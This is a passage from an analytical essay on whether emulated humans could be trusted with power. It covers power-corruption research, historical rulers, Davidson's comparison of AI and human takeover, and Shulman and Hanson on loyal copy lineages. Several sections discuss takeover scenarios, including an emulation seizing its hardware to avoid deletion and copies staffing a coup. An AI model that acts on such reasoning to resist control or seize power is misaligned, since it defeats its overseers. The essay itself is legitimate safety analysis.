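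Measuring something other than the tempting decision itself would give stronger evidence of change. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019) also varied the number of followers and options leaders had, then asked the leaders to reason about moral issues. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way.

In an experiment on narcissism by Mead and colleagues (2018), all 206 participants were told they had scored highest for leadership, according to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. Half were then told they would be the "boss" of a group task, controlling subordinates and rewards, and the other half that everyone would have equal control. Power increased the part of narcissism that involves entitlement and exploiting others, mainly in people with high testosterone. These two experiments are better evidence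 that power changes people, because the leaders earned nothing from their questionnaire answers, but neither shows that the change lasted beyond the experiment.

### The approach theory

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed the *approach theory* of power, which holds that powerful people pay attention to what they want and act on it because they have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can interfere. People without power depend on others, so they look out for threats and hold back.

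If the theory is right, power should make people act more, whether the action is kind or cruel. *From power to action* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2003) found that people who had power, or had just recalled having it, were more ready to act. In one experiment, this held whether acting meant giving to a shared pool or taking from one.

If power amplifies whatever someone already tends to do, good people should behave better with it. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh reported such a pattern in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001). They compared people who think of relationships in terms of others' needs with people who expect a return for every favour. In three studies, they subtly reminded participants of power, first through words and then through their surroundings, such as by seating them in a professor's chair. The reminders made the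 first group more responsible towards others and the second group more selfish.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found something similar for *moral identity*, or how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

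Bendahan and colleagues tested whether real power makes some people behave better, and did not find that it does. If it did, selectors could choose those people. Several weeks before their second experiment, they measured leaders' honesty with the HEXACO questionnaire, which some selectors might also use. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but when they gained power, their selfish choices increased about as much as other leaders' did.

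This may only mean that the experiment was too small. It had only 168 leaders, and detecting a difference in how power affects two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Honesty as measured by a questionnaire is also different from moral identity. Even so, this experiment gave people actual power, whereas the experiments with more encouraging results mostly reminded people of power.

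The kind of power may matter as well. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes three studies of people in Polish and American organisations. Power over others was associated with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life was associated with less of both. High office usually brings both kinds of power, but a project could separate them by letting an emulation decide how she spends her time and whether her saved states may be used, while giving her no authority over anyone else.

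### What has replicated

Giving someone power over a pot of money is expensive and awkward, so psychologists have often used *priming* instead, in which they expose people to a cue that is supposed to bring an idea to mind. Participants might unscramble sentences about authority, or write about a time they had power over somebody. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) criticise such methods, partly because participants may guess what the researcher hopes to see.

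Priming with subtle cues has a very poor replication record. Independent teams have tried 52 times to replicate such effects. None found a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. Attempts that included one of the original researchers succeeded in 12 of 18 cases, which could mean that the method takes skill or, equally, that believers find what they expect. Bargh, who co-wrote the 2001 study, also co-wrote the most famous priming paper, a 1996 report that words about old age made students walk more slowly. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a register of replication attempts, now lists that effect as reversed. How people behave in a professor's chair is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a template.

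Research on "power posing" has also replicated poorly. In 2010, researchers reported that holding an expansive posture for a minute or two raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people and found that the posture made them feel more powerful but changed neither their hormones nor their choices. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, still repeats the original claim without mentioning the failed replication.

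The link with testosterone is also doubtful. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* measured three months of testosterone in the hair of 1,002 young adults who played several games with money, and found no relation between the hormone and how they played. Nobody in that study gained power, so it doesn't directly contradict Bendahan and colleagues, who found that testosterone mattered most in combination with power. But their sample was much smaller, and combined effects like this often fail to replicate.

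The broadest summary, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), pooled 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. It found that a temporary sense of having power ("state power" in the title) had no significant overall effect on helping, donating or cooperating. Results did not clearly differ between studies that put people in a powerful role, asked them to remember one, or used word cues.

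The individual results behind this average vary widely, from −2.2 to +1.9 standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues found that the kind of appeal and whether anyone was watching seemed to explain part of this variation. Power made people more generous, by 0.72 standard deviations, when a request stressed what they would gain, but had no clear effect when the request stressed the good of others. Power also made people more generous, by 0.75 standard deviations, when others could see what they did. It made them less generous, by 0.37, when nobody could see, though this last figure might be due to chance. If the pattern is real, public generosity would be a poor guide to what a powerful person does in private, which should worry selectors.

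However, all ten results for visible behaviour come from four papers. Two of these, one of them unpublished, seem to report the same two experiments, because their group sizes and proportions of women are identical. The appendix also contains errors, such as negative effects with entirely positive uncertainty ranges. A careful recount could easily shrink or eliminate the reported difference between public and private behaviour.

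Even a correct average of zero would not show that power is harmless, because a leader could donate as much as before and still take more from her followers when she had the chance. Bendahan and colleagues measured this kind of taking. But other findings in this field are also likely to be exaggerated. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, the original effects were on average about twice as large as those in the replications (Kvarven and colleagues, 2019).

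Many experiments also compare powerful people with powerless ones, with no ordinary group in between. *Low power individuals in social power research*, by Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, examines this problem in detail. If the two groups differ, the powerless may be the ones who changed. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, for example, links lower power to more lying by people who want to look good.

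### From fifteen minutes to years in office

In Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment, the briefing and game took about fifteen minutes, and leaders earned an average of $15.60. In the second, they earned up to $98. No leader in either experiment could punish a critic, choose their own advisers or stay in charge after the session, and the experimenter had more power than any of them. A student who takes a few extra dollars from a stranger might also refuse to do anything seriously harmful, so even the 78% is weak evidence of what people would do with control of a government.

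In a workplace experiment that its researchers describe on an LSE blog, employees reported treating colleagues more abusively on days when the researchers had made them feel powerful than on ordinary days. They also felt that colleagues had treated them with less respect. The experiment compared the same people on different days in a real job, but it relied on their own reports and on a feeling of power that lasted a day.

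Psychologists have mainly had to rely on biography to study the effects of holding power for years. David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, used the term *hubris syndrome* in a 2007 book. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson set out a formal definition after studying American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. They describe it as a disorder that develops in people who have held power for years, with great success and few constraints. Its 14 signs include contempt for other people's advice, recklessness and loss of contact with reality. In an interview with the British Psychological Society, Owen says that it occurs in people who had normal personalities before they took office, which, if true, means that power changed them.

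Owen and Davidson tried to exclude other causes. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, Owen set aside leaders whose conduct might reflect depression, alcoholism or another illness, and separated the full syndrome from hubristic traits alone. But the two men both wrote the list of signs and judged who had them. They used accounts by people who already knew how each leader's career had ended and may have looked harder for arrogance in those who failed. Seven of the signs are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, so an ambitious person who hid their narcissism until they won office would look much like someone who became narcissistic in office.

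The threshold is also low, since a leader needs only three of the 14 signs, including at least one of the five that Owen and Davidson consider unique to the syndrome. If a determined biographer could find each sign in one leader in five, whether or not the leader had a disorder, and the signs were unrelated, nearly half of all leaders would qualify by chance. Power may well have changed some of these leaders, but to show this, researchers would need to assess politicians before they took office and at intervals afterwards, using raters who didn't know who had won. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen said it might take another twenty years for the syndrome to gain acceptance.

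Owen's remedies don't depend on the diagnosis of hubris syndrome. Owen and Davidson recommend term limits and leaders who can listen to advice and tolerate being laughed at. Owen also values what Louis Howe, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, called a "toe-holder", a trusted person who restrains a leader. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a half-hour talk with a human toe-holder would take about three weeks of subjective time, and she might stop asking for one.

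### What a project could use

An average person would probably behave somewhat more selfishly with more power. Nobody knows how strong this tendency is, and nobody can extrapolate it from stakes of a few dollars to control of an army. It is also unclear how much of the tendency comes from a change in the person.

People differ in how they respond to power, and an emulation project needs only a few people. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, 67 leaders rejected the selfish option before gaining power, and 13 of them never chose it in the last two stages. Selectors could look for people like these by giving candidates some real authority and watching what they do with it. But some of the 13 may have found the sums too small to bother with, and nobody has checked whether such people would reject the selfish option again when the stakes were higher.

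Selecting people who score well on honesty might help less than it seems. If they start out better than others but change just as fast, their margin of safety shrinks with every increase in power. That margin might be enough for a short job with limited authority, but not for a lineage of emulations that kept acquiring more.

Emulations would allow an experiment that is impossible with biological people. Testers could start two copies from the same saved state, put one in charge of a large staff, and give the other equally interesting work with no authority over anyone. After twenty subjective years, they could take away the first copy's authority and see whether it began to behave like the second again. Because the copies started out identical, any difference between them could come only from their experiences since. With several pairs, the testers could tell how much of the difference came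 from power and how much from chance events. They would learn how that particular template responds to power, at least to power that they could take back, which they can't learn from an average over business students.

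## How have rulers with few checks behaved?

Experimenters cannot give someone a country to run, so the best evidence about lasting power comes from people who have held it. But countries do not get their rulers at random, so it is hard to tell what a ruler caused. A failing economy may bring a bad ruler to power, and a ruler who looks disastrous may have taken over a country already in crisis. Economists have found two partial ways around this problem, one using rulers who died unexpectedly and the other using royal family trees.

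### When rulers die by chance

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War. They left out assassinations because hard times might provoke them, whereas the timing of a heart attack has little to do with the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than at other times.

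Growth changed by more than chance would explain. In these countries, annual growth in income per person had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Chance alone would give the difference between two five-year averages a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of

2 × 6² ÷ 5 = 14.4.

The actual variance was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. Each difference depends on two leaders, the one who died and the one who took over. Assuming that their quality is unrelated, each accounts for half the excess, or about 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average would therefore raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

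The effect came from autocracies, where the figure was 2.1 percentage points. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. The effect was particularly strong in autocracies without political parties, and Jones and Olken found none in those with parties. It was also much stronger in those without a legislature. These smaller groups contain few deaths, so the details are uncertain, but the results all suggest that rulers' personal qualities matter most when nobody can contest their decisions.

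Autocrats were not clearly worse for growth on average. Growth rose by 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 after democratic leaders died, but the difference could be due to chance. Autocracy made it matter more who ruled, for better or worse. An emulation project that gave a template's copies unchecked power would likewise make the outcome depend more on whom it chose to copy.

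Jones and Olken also tested Lord Acton's claim that "power tends to corrupt". If rulers get worse with time, growth should improve most after the death of someone who had ruled for decades, but the length of a leader's rule did not predict how growth changed after the leader's death, even among autocrats. They cite a study by Clague and colleagues, who found that property rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat stays in power.

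This is some evidence against a steady decline in office, but it isn't strong. An economy can grow while its ruler tortures people. Less capable autocrats also lose power sooner, so those who last for decades may have been unusually capable from the start, which could hide a decline in each of them.

Emulating someone who had already ruled well might not avoid the gamble, because it is hard to tell which leaders were good for economic growth, even after they have left office. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual leaders had contributed to growth and found that few of the contributions were statistically significant, although leaders matter in general.

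### Kings and queens

Europe's monarchies chose rulers by birth, which is closer to random selection than an election or a coup is. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, uses this to study 339 monarchs of 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. Its ratings of the monarchs' mental ability come from Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century historian. Because historians may overrate a monarch whose country did well, the paper also uses an objective measure, how closely related the monarch's parents were.

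Inbreeding lowers mental ability on average, but royal families didn't know this. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, came from so many marriages between relatives that he was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. Much of this inbreeding came from marriages several generations earlier, so nobody had chosen it with the state of the country in mind. It therefore worked somewhat like an experiment that assigned ability to kings at random.

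Rulers who were more inbred did worse. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a ruler one standard deviation more able than average expanded the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by about 14%. The effect of ability was about the same when they looked only at rulers without substantial limits on their authority, but close to zero for rulers who faced such limits, such as a strong parliament. In England, for example, able monarchs coincided with better times before 1600 but not afterward, when parliament grew stronger.

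The comparison between constrained and unconstrained rulers is statistically weaker than the main result, though it agrees with what Jones and Olken found in modern autocracies. A bigger limitation is that Woods rated intelligence, not kindness or honesty. The able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles and took more land, which was good for their states and probably less good for their neighbours. An emulation project would want talented people to emulate, but talent makes an unchecked ruler better at getting whatever they want.

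### Leaving when the term ends

Whether a ruler leaves office on time is a more direct sign of character than economic growth is. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) surveyed 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half did. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so about two in nine of the presidents due to leave stayed on.

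None of these rulers openly ignored the constitution's term limit. Most tried to amend the constitution. Others brought in a new one and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked a court to reinterpret the limit, or delayed the election. Some installed a successor they hoped to control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev, but this failed two times out of three. An emulated ruler could leave office on time and hand over to a copy of herself, who would be a more promising successor. A law that limited each individual to one term might allow this.

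Two-thirds of the presidents left, but some of them would probably have stayed if they had expected to get away with it. When attempts to stay failed, the usual reason was mass protest, and a president who foresaw protests might leave quietly and look principled.

Dictators have even more reason to stay in power. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz distinguish dictatorships run by a party or an army from personal ones, in which a single ruler controls appointments and the security services. They find that personal dictatorships are less likely to give way to democracy, and that their rulers more often end up in exile, in prison or dead. A ruler who expects to be killed if he steps down may hold on to power even if he doesn't enjoy it.

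### Washington and Mao

George Washington gave up great power twice. In 1783, after commanding the army that won American independence, he resigned and went home to his farm, so the people who later chose him as president had rare evidence that he could let go of power. He left the presidency after eight years, although no law required it. According to Bunk's *When Presidents Sought a Third (and Fourth) Term*, his example became a custom that Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt tried and failed to break, before Franklin Roosevelt succeeded in 1940. But Washington also held people in slavery all his adult life, and while he was president he tried to recover Ona Judge, a young woman who had escaped from his household. Selectors who looked only at his public career would have seen him give up power over citizens who could have resisted him, and missed that he kept it over people who had almost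 no means of resisting.

Mao Zedong's rule became more destructive as fewer people could contradict him. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into huge communes. The following summer Peng Dehuai, his defence minister, wrote him a private letter about its failures. Mao dismissed Peng and the party turned on others who had doubts, so officials stopped reporting bad news while the famine got worse. Tens of millions died. Senior colleagues then regained some control over the economy, but in 1966 Mao set students and soldiers against them in the Cultural Revolution, and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in custody. Growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death, by Jones and Olken's figures. Mao had already ordered purges and mass executions before 1958, so the loss of checks may have let him do more of what he was always willing to do, rather than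 corrupting him.

These two men are famous because of how they used power, so they are a poor guide to how power usually affects people. Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders, most of whom are largely forgotten outside their own countries. A would-be tyrant whose parliament stopped him looks like an ordinary politician in the records. Althaus and Baumann list some relatively benign autocrats, including Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain, but examples chosen because they ruled well are a poor guide for the same reason.

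Most autocrats fought or schemed their way to the top, or inherited a throne. An emulation project would choose its templates deliberately, and might choose people who never sought power and would never have become rulers. The historical record doesn't show how such people would behave with few checks on their power.

### Would rule by a few people be worse than rule by AI?

The emulation-first idea depends on the assumption that human motives are safer than those of an AI built by other means. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, questions this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He compares an AI system seizing control with a person or small group using AI to seize it. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad, though he calls his essay a rough note.

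Davidson starts with where people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson thought the AI systems of early 2025 were already much nicer than people.

But most people would never seize the world, so the relevant comparison is with someone who would. Davidson expects such a person to be self-obsessed, with strong dark traits, and possibly vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seized power would have done so despite its developers' attempts to make it cooperative and obedient. Davidson thinks their attempt to give it good values could still have partly succeeded, in which case it might want a world that people would recognise as good. He also expects it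 to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler.

Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. People's wishes vary within a fairly familiar range, but nobody knows what future AI systems will want. If AI values vary more widely, the systems that seize power could be much worse than the people who would seize it. Developers may also train AI systems mostly on automated tasks that reward results instead of kindness. A system with drives formed this way might fill the future with things of almost no value to anyone.

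Readers who discussed the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, disagreed about where these arguments lead. One found them a better case for preferring human rule. Another objected that AI systems trained by reward often learn goals their trainers never intended, and that such a system might well exterminate humanity, which almost no competent person wants. Humanity could not recover from extinction, whereas people living under a tyrant might one day be free.

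A critic of this argument replied that no human has ever had enough power to test it. The critic argued that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation, and that he might have killed nearly everyone if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The defender of human rule answered that most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as being loved or feared, has to come from other people, so even a selfish ruler would keep some alive. The critic doubted this because artificial companions might be funnier, kinder and more attractive than human ones.

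The disagreement depends partly on how strange an AI's goals would be, and partly on how a person would behave if they no longer needed anyone else. An accurate emulation would have human goals rather than alien ones, but there would still be reason to worry about who seizes power. Emulations who took over would mostly be those whose dark traits the selectors had missed, or whom power had made worse. Screening for sadism would therefore be worthwhile even if it did nothing to prevent a takeover, because it might make the resulting regime less terrible.

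Davidson compares how bad an AI takeover and a human takeover would be, not how likely they are. Someone who agreed with him could still support emulation if it made an AI takeover much less likely and a human one only slightly more likely. Someone who disagreed could still oppose emulation if it reduced the chance of an AI takeover only slightly and greatly raised the chance of a human one.

### A thousand years in one

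Speed makes even a small risk of corruption serious. Suppose an emulation with great power has a 1% chance of turning abusive in each subjective year. The chance that she is still behaving well after *t* subjective years is 0.99 raised to the power *t*, which is 90% after 10 years, 37% after 100, and almost zero after 1,000. At 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 subjective years pass in one calendar year.

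The 1% is only an assumption, but there is no historical reason to think it too high. If about a third of presidents try to outstay their terms after roughly ten years in office, that works out to a risk of about 4% a year. Trying to stay is not the same as turning abusive, and presidents face the temptation mainly at the end of their terms. Still, at 4% a year, the chance that a ruler would go a century without trying would be under 2%.

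The answer changes if some people carry no such risk. Suppose half of all templates would never become abusive, and the other half have a 2% chance of becoming abusive each year. The average risk in the first year is still 1%. The table compares the two cases.

| Subjective years in power | Calendar time at 1,000 times speed | Still behaving well if everyone has a 1% risk | Still behaving well if half have no risk and half have 2% |
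|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 days | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.004% | 50% |

The two cases look almost the same after ten years, which is about as long as most leaders stay in office. It would therefore be hard to tell from historical records whether incorruptible people exist, although the long-term prospects of a lineage depend on whether they do.

If incorruptible people do exist, a long trial would help to identify them. An emulation from the mixed group who had behaved well for 200 subjective years would have a 98% chance of being incorruptible. At 1,000 times speed, this would take about ten weeks. But if everyone had the same 1% risk each year, an emulation who had behaved well for 200 years would still have a 1% risk in the next. The project would also have to give her real power, or power she believed was real, for those 200 years, and survive the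 cases in which she failed.

Regular resets would make abuse rarer only if the risk grew with time in power. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, a fresh copy would be as likely to start abusing power in its first year as the old copy was in its hundredth. Resets could still cut abuse short, provided the emulation allowed them. If the risk instead started at zero and rose by 0.1 percentage points a year, a single emulation would have less than a 1% chance of serving a century without abusing power. Ten copies serving ten years each, all started from the original saved state, would have about a 61% chance. Jones and Olken's finding about long-serving leaders is a small reason to doubt that the risk rises like this.

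### How an emulated ruler would differ

Even the most powerful dictators have depended on other people to arrest critics, collect taxes and guard the palace, and any of those people might refuse. When Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso tried to extend his rule in 2014, protesters burned down the parliament and he fled. Crowds can force out a ruler this way only if soldiers are unwilling to kill enough of them. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were all copies of herself might never face such a refusal, since whatever persuaded her to give an order might also persuade them to carry it out.

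Human rulers also die, and their countries sometimes change course afterwards. China began to open its economy within a few years of Mao's death, and Mozambique, whose economy had shrunk by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, moved towards free markets and peace after he died in a plane crash. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with access to mind uploading, which might have let them rule for ever. An emulated ruler with backups in several places could survive accidents as well as old age.

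An emulation might be kinder than past dictators if its power were secure. Dictators fear overthrow, and much of their cruelty is meant to prevent it. They kill rivals, spy on friends and punish whole families as a warning. Davidson suggests that somebody who already ruled the world, with advanced technology and plenty of everything, might behave better because they would have less reason to mistreat people. Security would not restrain a ruler who enjoyed cruelty or believed that some cause required it. Mao's plan to make China rich, for instance, led to a famine.

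An emulation would not start out secure either. While a controller could delete her, she might have more to fear than most dictators, and a strong reason to seize the machines she runs on.

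## Would copies of one person stay loyal to each other?

An army of copies of one obedient soldier might never refuse to fire on a crowd, and copies of a more principled soldier might reliably protect a democracy, provided that the copies kept the original's character. Much of what people hope and fear from emulation therefore depends on whether copies of one person would stay alike and loyal to each other.

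### The superorganism argument

Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour lineages whose copies stayed loyal to each other. He calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if all of them are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, somewhat as worker ants do for their colony.

Copies of the same saved state start out with the same motives, and short working lives would keep those motives from drifting apart. If every copy agreed to be deleted after a short period and was replaced by a fresh one, an operator could keep any number of workers with the same loyalties for as long as the work lasted.

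Shulman thinks these groups would also be more productive. On tasks that take less than about an hour, they might multiply output severalfold by starting a new copy of a worker at her best for each task and deleting it afterwards. Training would bring larger gains, because a lineage could teach thousands of copies in different ways, make more copies of those who learned the most and delete the rest. An emulation who cared about her own survival would try to escape from such a programme, while a member of a superorganism would accept it.

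In an unregulated market, employers would keep making copies until an emulation's wage barely covered the cost of running her. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations who refused deletion could no longer afford the computers they run on. A government could forbid this. But Shulman thinks an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon be strong enough to dictate terms to one that didn't.

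Superorganisms might also have an advantage in war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own people to retaliation. Ordinary citizens would regard that as a catastrophe, but the members of a superorganism might regard it as no worse than their daily deletions, because they could restart the dead from saved states once they had rebuilt the computers. An enemy could not deter them by threatening to kill them, though it might by threatening to destroy their saved states.

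A government could use the same methods to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force whose members all shared the same politics and never changed them. There might be one such copy for each of the other residents. Shulman notes that a government could use these copies to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

None of this requires an unusually selfless template. Suppose she cares only about her own future and counts any copies of herself as part of it. Before the copying, she cares equally about both people she will become, so she would want each of them to care about the other and would choose training that made them do so.

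### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that cooperation can bring huge gains, but doubts that shared values would do much to bring it about. People who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. For example, two copies of a nurse who both want to save as many patients as possible may run to the same bed.

Hanson also notes that the parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family do, and a small team more closely than a nation. He concludes that sharing values gets harder as a group grows. He suspects Shulman of picturing a mind's values as a small file that is easy to duplicate. In a large mind, values may be mixed up with everything else, so that a copy who adapts to a new job also changes what she wants. Finding and reversing such changes could take a lot of work.

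Regular resets would prevent the changes, but they would do so by stopping copies from adapting to their work. One copy might spend a year learning to run a power station and another a year learning to negotiate with its suppliers, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both skills. An organisation that always went back to one snapshot would have to use whoever was best on average, who might be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson argues that evolution has already fitted people to work in loyal teams, so training copies to be more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

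He believes that contracts and property could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and emulations could live on similar terms. Before being copied, an emulation could even agree that each copy would start with certain resources and that the copy's life would end when she could no longer pay for it. The copy would need to accept that end peacefully but wouldn't need to share anyone's aims. A lineage would need property law anyway, to stop other lineages from stealing from its members or enslaving them, and applying the same law between copies would cost little.

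Hanson seems right about most of an economy, where workers have to learn from their particular jobs. His case is weaker for the jobs that matter most in seizing or keeping power. A detective would be useless if she forgot her district every evening, but a guard at a door needs to know little beyond what is in the snapshot or on a page of orders. Contracts also need someone to enforce them, and when the police are the danger, there may be nobody above them to do it. Shulman's argument is strongest here, since he claims that superorganisms could coordinate where the law can't help.

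Hanson concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. He denies only that this would lead to much more coordination on larger scales. But a coup doesn't require coordination across a whole civilisation, so loyalty on the scale Hanson allows might be enough if several thousand copies held the right posts.

### Life in a clan

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a society of emulations. He calls all the copies of one person a *clan*, and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He thinks members would trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins, so clans would act as units when they raised money, accepted legal liability, bargained over wages or took part in politics.

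This trust would take some effort to maintain. Hanson expects clans to keep their members from arguing or competing with each other, and thinks members would bond better if they avoided meeting directly. According to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, an economics website, emulations who made a plan and then split into many copies to carry it out would probably feel that they were all the same person, while copies who openly disagreed would feel more like different people. Clans might therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasise the early life that everyone remembers. That might keep a lineage loyal, but it would also keep members who noticed a mistake from speaking up.

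Copies who last a day or less do most of the work in Hanson's imagined society. He calls them *spurs*, and estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although they would give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Emulations would see the end of a spur as a part of their lives they had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Hanson is closer to Shulman on this point than his blog post suggests.

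Hanson also expects clan members to form other loyalties. Because they would feel secure in their clan, most would focus on identifying with their job, team and workmates, and newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures. He thinks clan loyalty would still make nepotism a bigger problem than it is in human families, and that emulations would need strong policies to suppress it.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage on Econlib, doubts that clans would form at all. He expects humans to own "robot-like" emulations who identify with their owners' interests. If he is right, copies might work together perfectly without being loyal to each other, and the owner's character would matter much more than that of the person copied.

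### Why identical copies might fight

Two copies of a woman whose strongest wish is "I want to live" would want different things if the available computer could run only one of them. Their wishes are worded identically, but "I" refers to a different person in each. If her strongest wish were for malaria to end, the copies would want the same thing and could toss a coin for the computer. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argued that neither copies who all put the individual first nor a lineage of psychopaths would gain much from sharing their values.

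Before being copied, the woman could promise that whichever copy lost the coin toss would accept deletion. This would be sensible, since otherwise the two copies might fight and both might lose. But after the toss, the loser would have a strong reason to break the promise, and the winner would know how tempted the loser was.

Exact copies have an advantage in some conflicts. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Two copies just started from the same snapshot, facing the same choice in the same surroundings, would almost certainly choose alike, so a copy who cooperated could expect the other to cooperate too. Some philosophers think this makes it rational to cooperate. Others object that one copy's choice can't cause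 the other's. The argument works only while the copies' situations match, so it doesn't apply between a copy who is about to be deleted and the one who will replace her.

Whether she would fear deletion depends partly on what she thinks survival is. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is *Relation R*, which consists of psychological connectedness, continuity or both, rather than personal identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which can link an old woman to a childhood she has mostly forgotten. Shulman quotes these definitions because someone who accepts Parfit's view could regard a copy as carrying on what matters about her.

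Relation R links the template to each copy, but it links the copies to each other only through the past they share. If an operator deleted one copy an hour after the split, everything in her mind except that hour's experiences would continue in the other. After ten years apart, the loss would include ten years of memories, friendships and plans. Someone who agreed with Parfit would therefore have good reason to accept deletion at first, but less and less reason as time passed, which supports Shulman's case for short lives.

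However, many people disagree with Parfit. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey that Shulman cites, philosophers were almost evenly divided over whether someone survives as a copy. Even a volunteer who sincerely held Parfit's view before the scan might find little comfort in it an hour before her own deletion.

### What twins suggest

Nobody has ever copied a person, but identical twins come closest. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma game. Identical twins cooperated more often and more consistently than fraternal twins.

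Other studies have found smaller differences, or none. In *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), researchers watched 883 six-year-old twins do a task, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for their twin. The identical pairs did no better than the fraternal ones when working for their twin.

Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, interviewed 1,443 Spanish adults by telephone. They asked how strongly each person agreed, from 0 to 10, with the statement "I would sacrifice my life to save my twin's life". Identical twins averaged 7.91 and fraternal twins of the same sex 7.44. The gap between women and men in these pairs was more than twice as large, at 8.21 to 7.14, so being an identical twin mattered less than being a woman. Identical twins were also no more willing than same-sex fraternal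 twins to hit or hurt someone else to defend their twin. All of these answers are only what people said they would do, and few of them will ever face the choice.

Similar minds may find it easier to act together without talking. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions individually and then tried to match each other's answers without discussing them. Overall, identical twins agreed more than fraternal twins or unrelated siblings of the same age. This ability would help two copies who had lost contact pick the same meeting place, but it wouldn't help the two nurses, who need to go to different beds.

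Copies would start out much more alike than twins, because they would share every memory up to the scan as well as their genes. But twins show how far experience can separate people who begin alike. *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017) describes Jack and Oskar, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Jewish father and a Catholic mother. Their parents separated when they were six months old. Jack stayed in Trinidad, grew up Jewish and became fiercely pro-British. Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany, joined the Hitler Youth and became fiercely pro-German. They had a cold reunion at 20 and parted with no intention of seeing each other again.

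Researchers later found that the two men had similar abilities and personalities. In the same research project, identical twins' personality scores typically correlated at about 0.5, whether they had grown up together or apart. Jack and Oskar had also reacted to fear in the same way, by hiding the half of their ancestry that would have put them in danger where they lived. Each eventually realised that he would have held the opinions he now loathed if he had grown up in the other's place. A selector who studied such a man's personality could learn a lot about how his copies would behave, but very little about which side they would take after years in different places.

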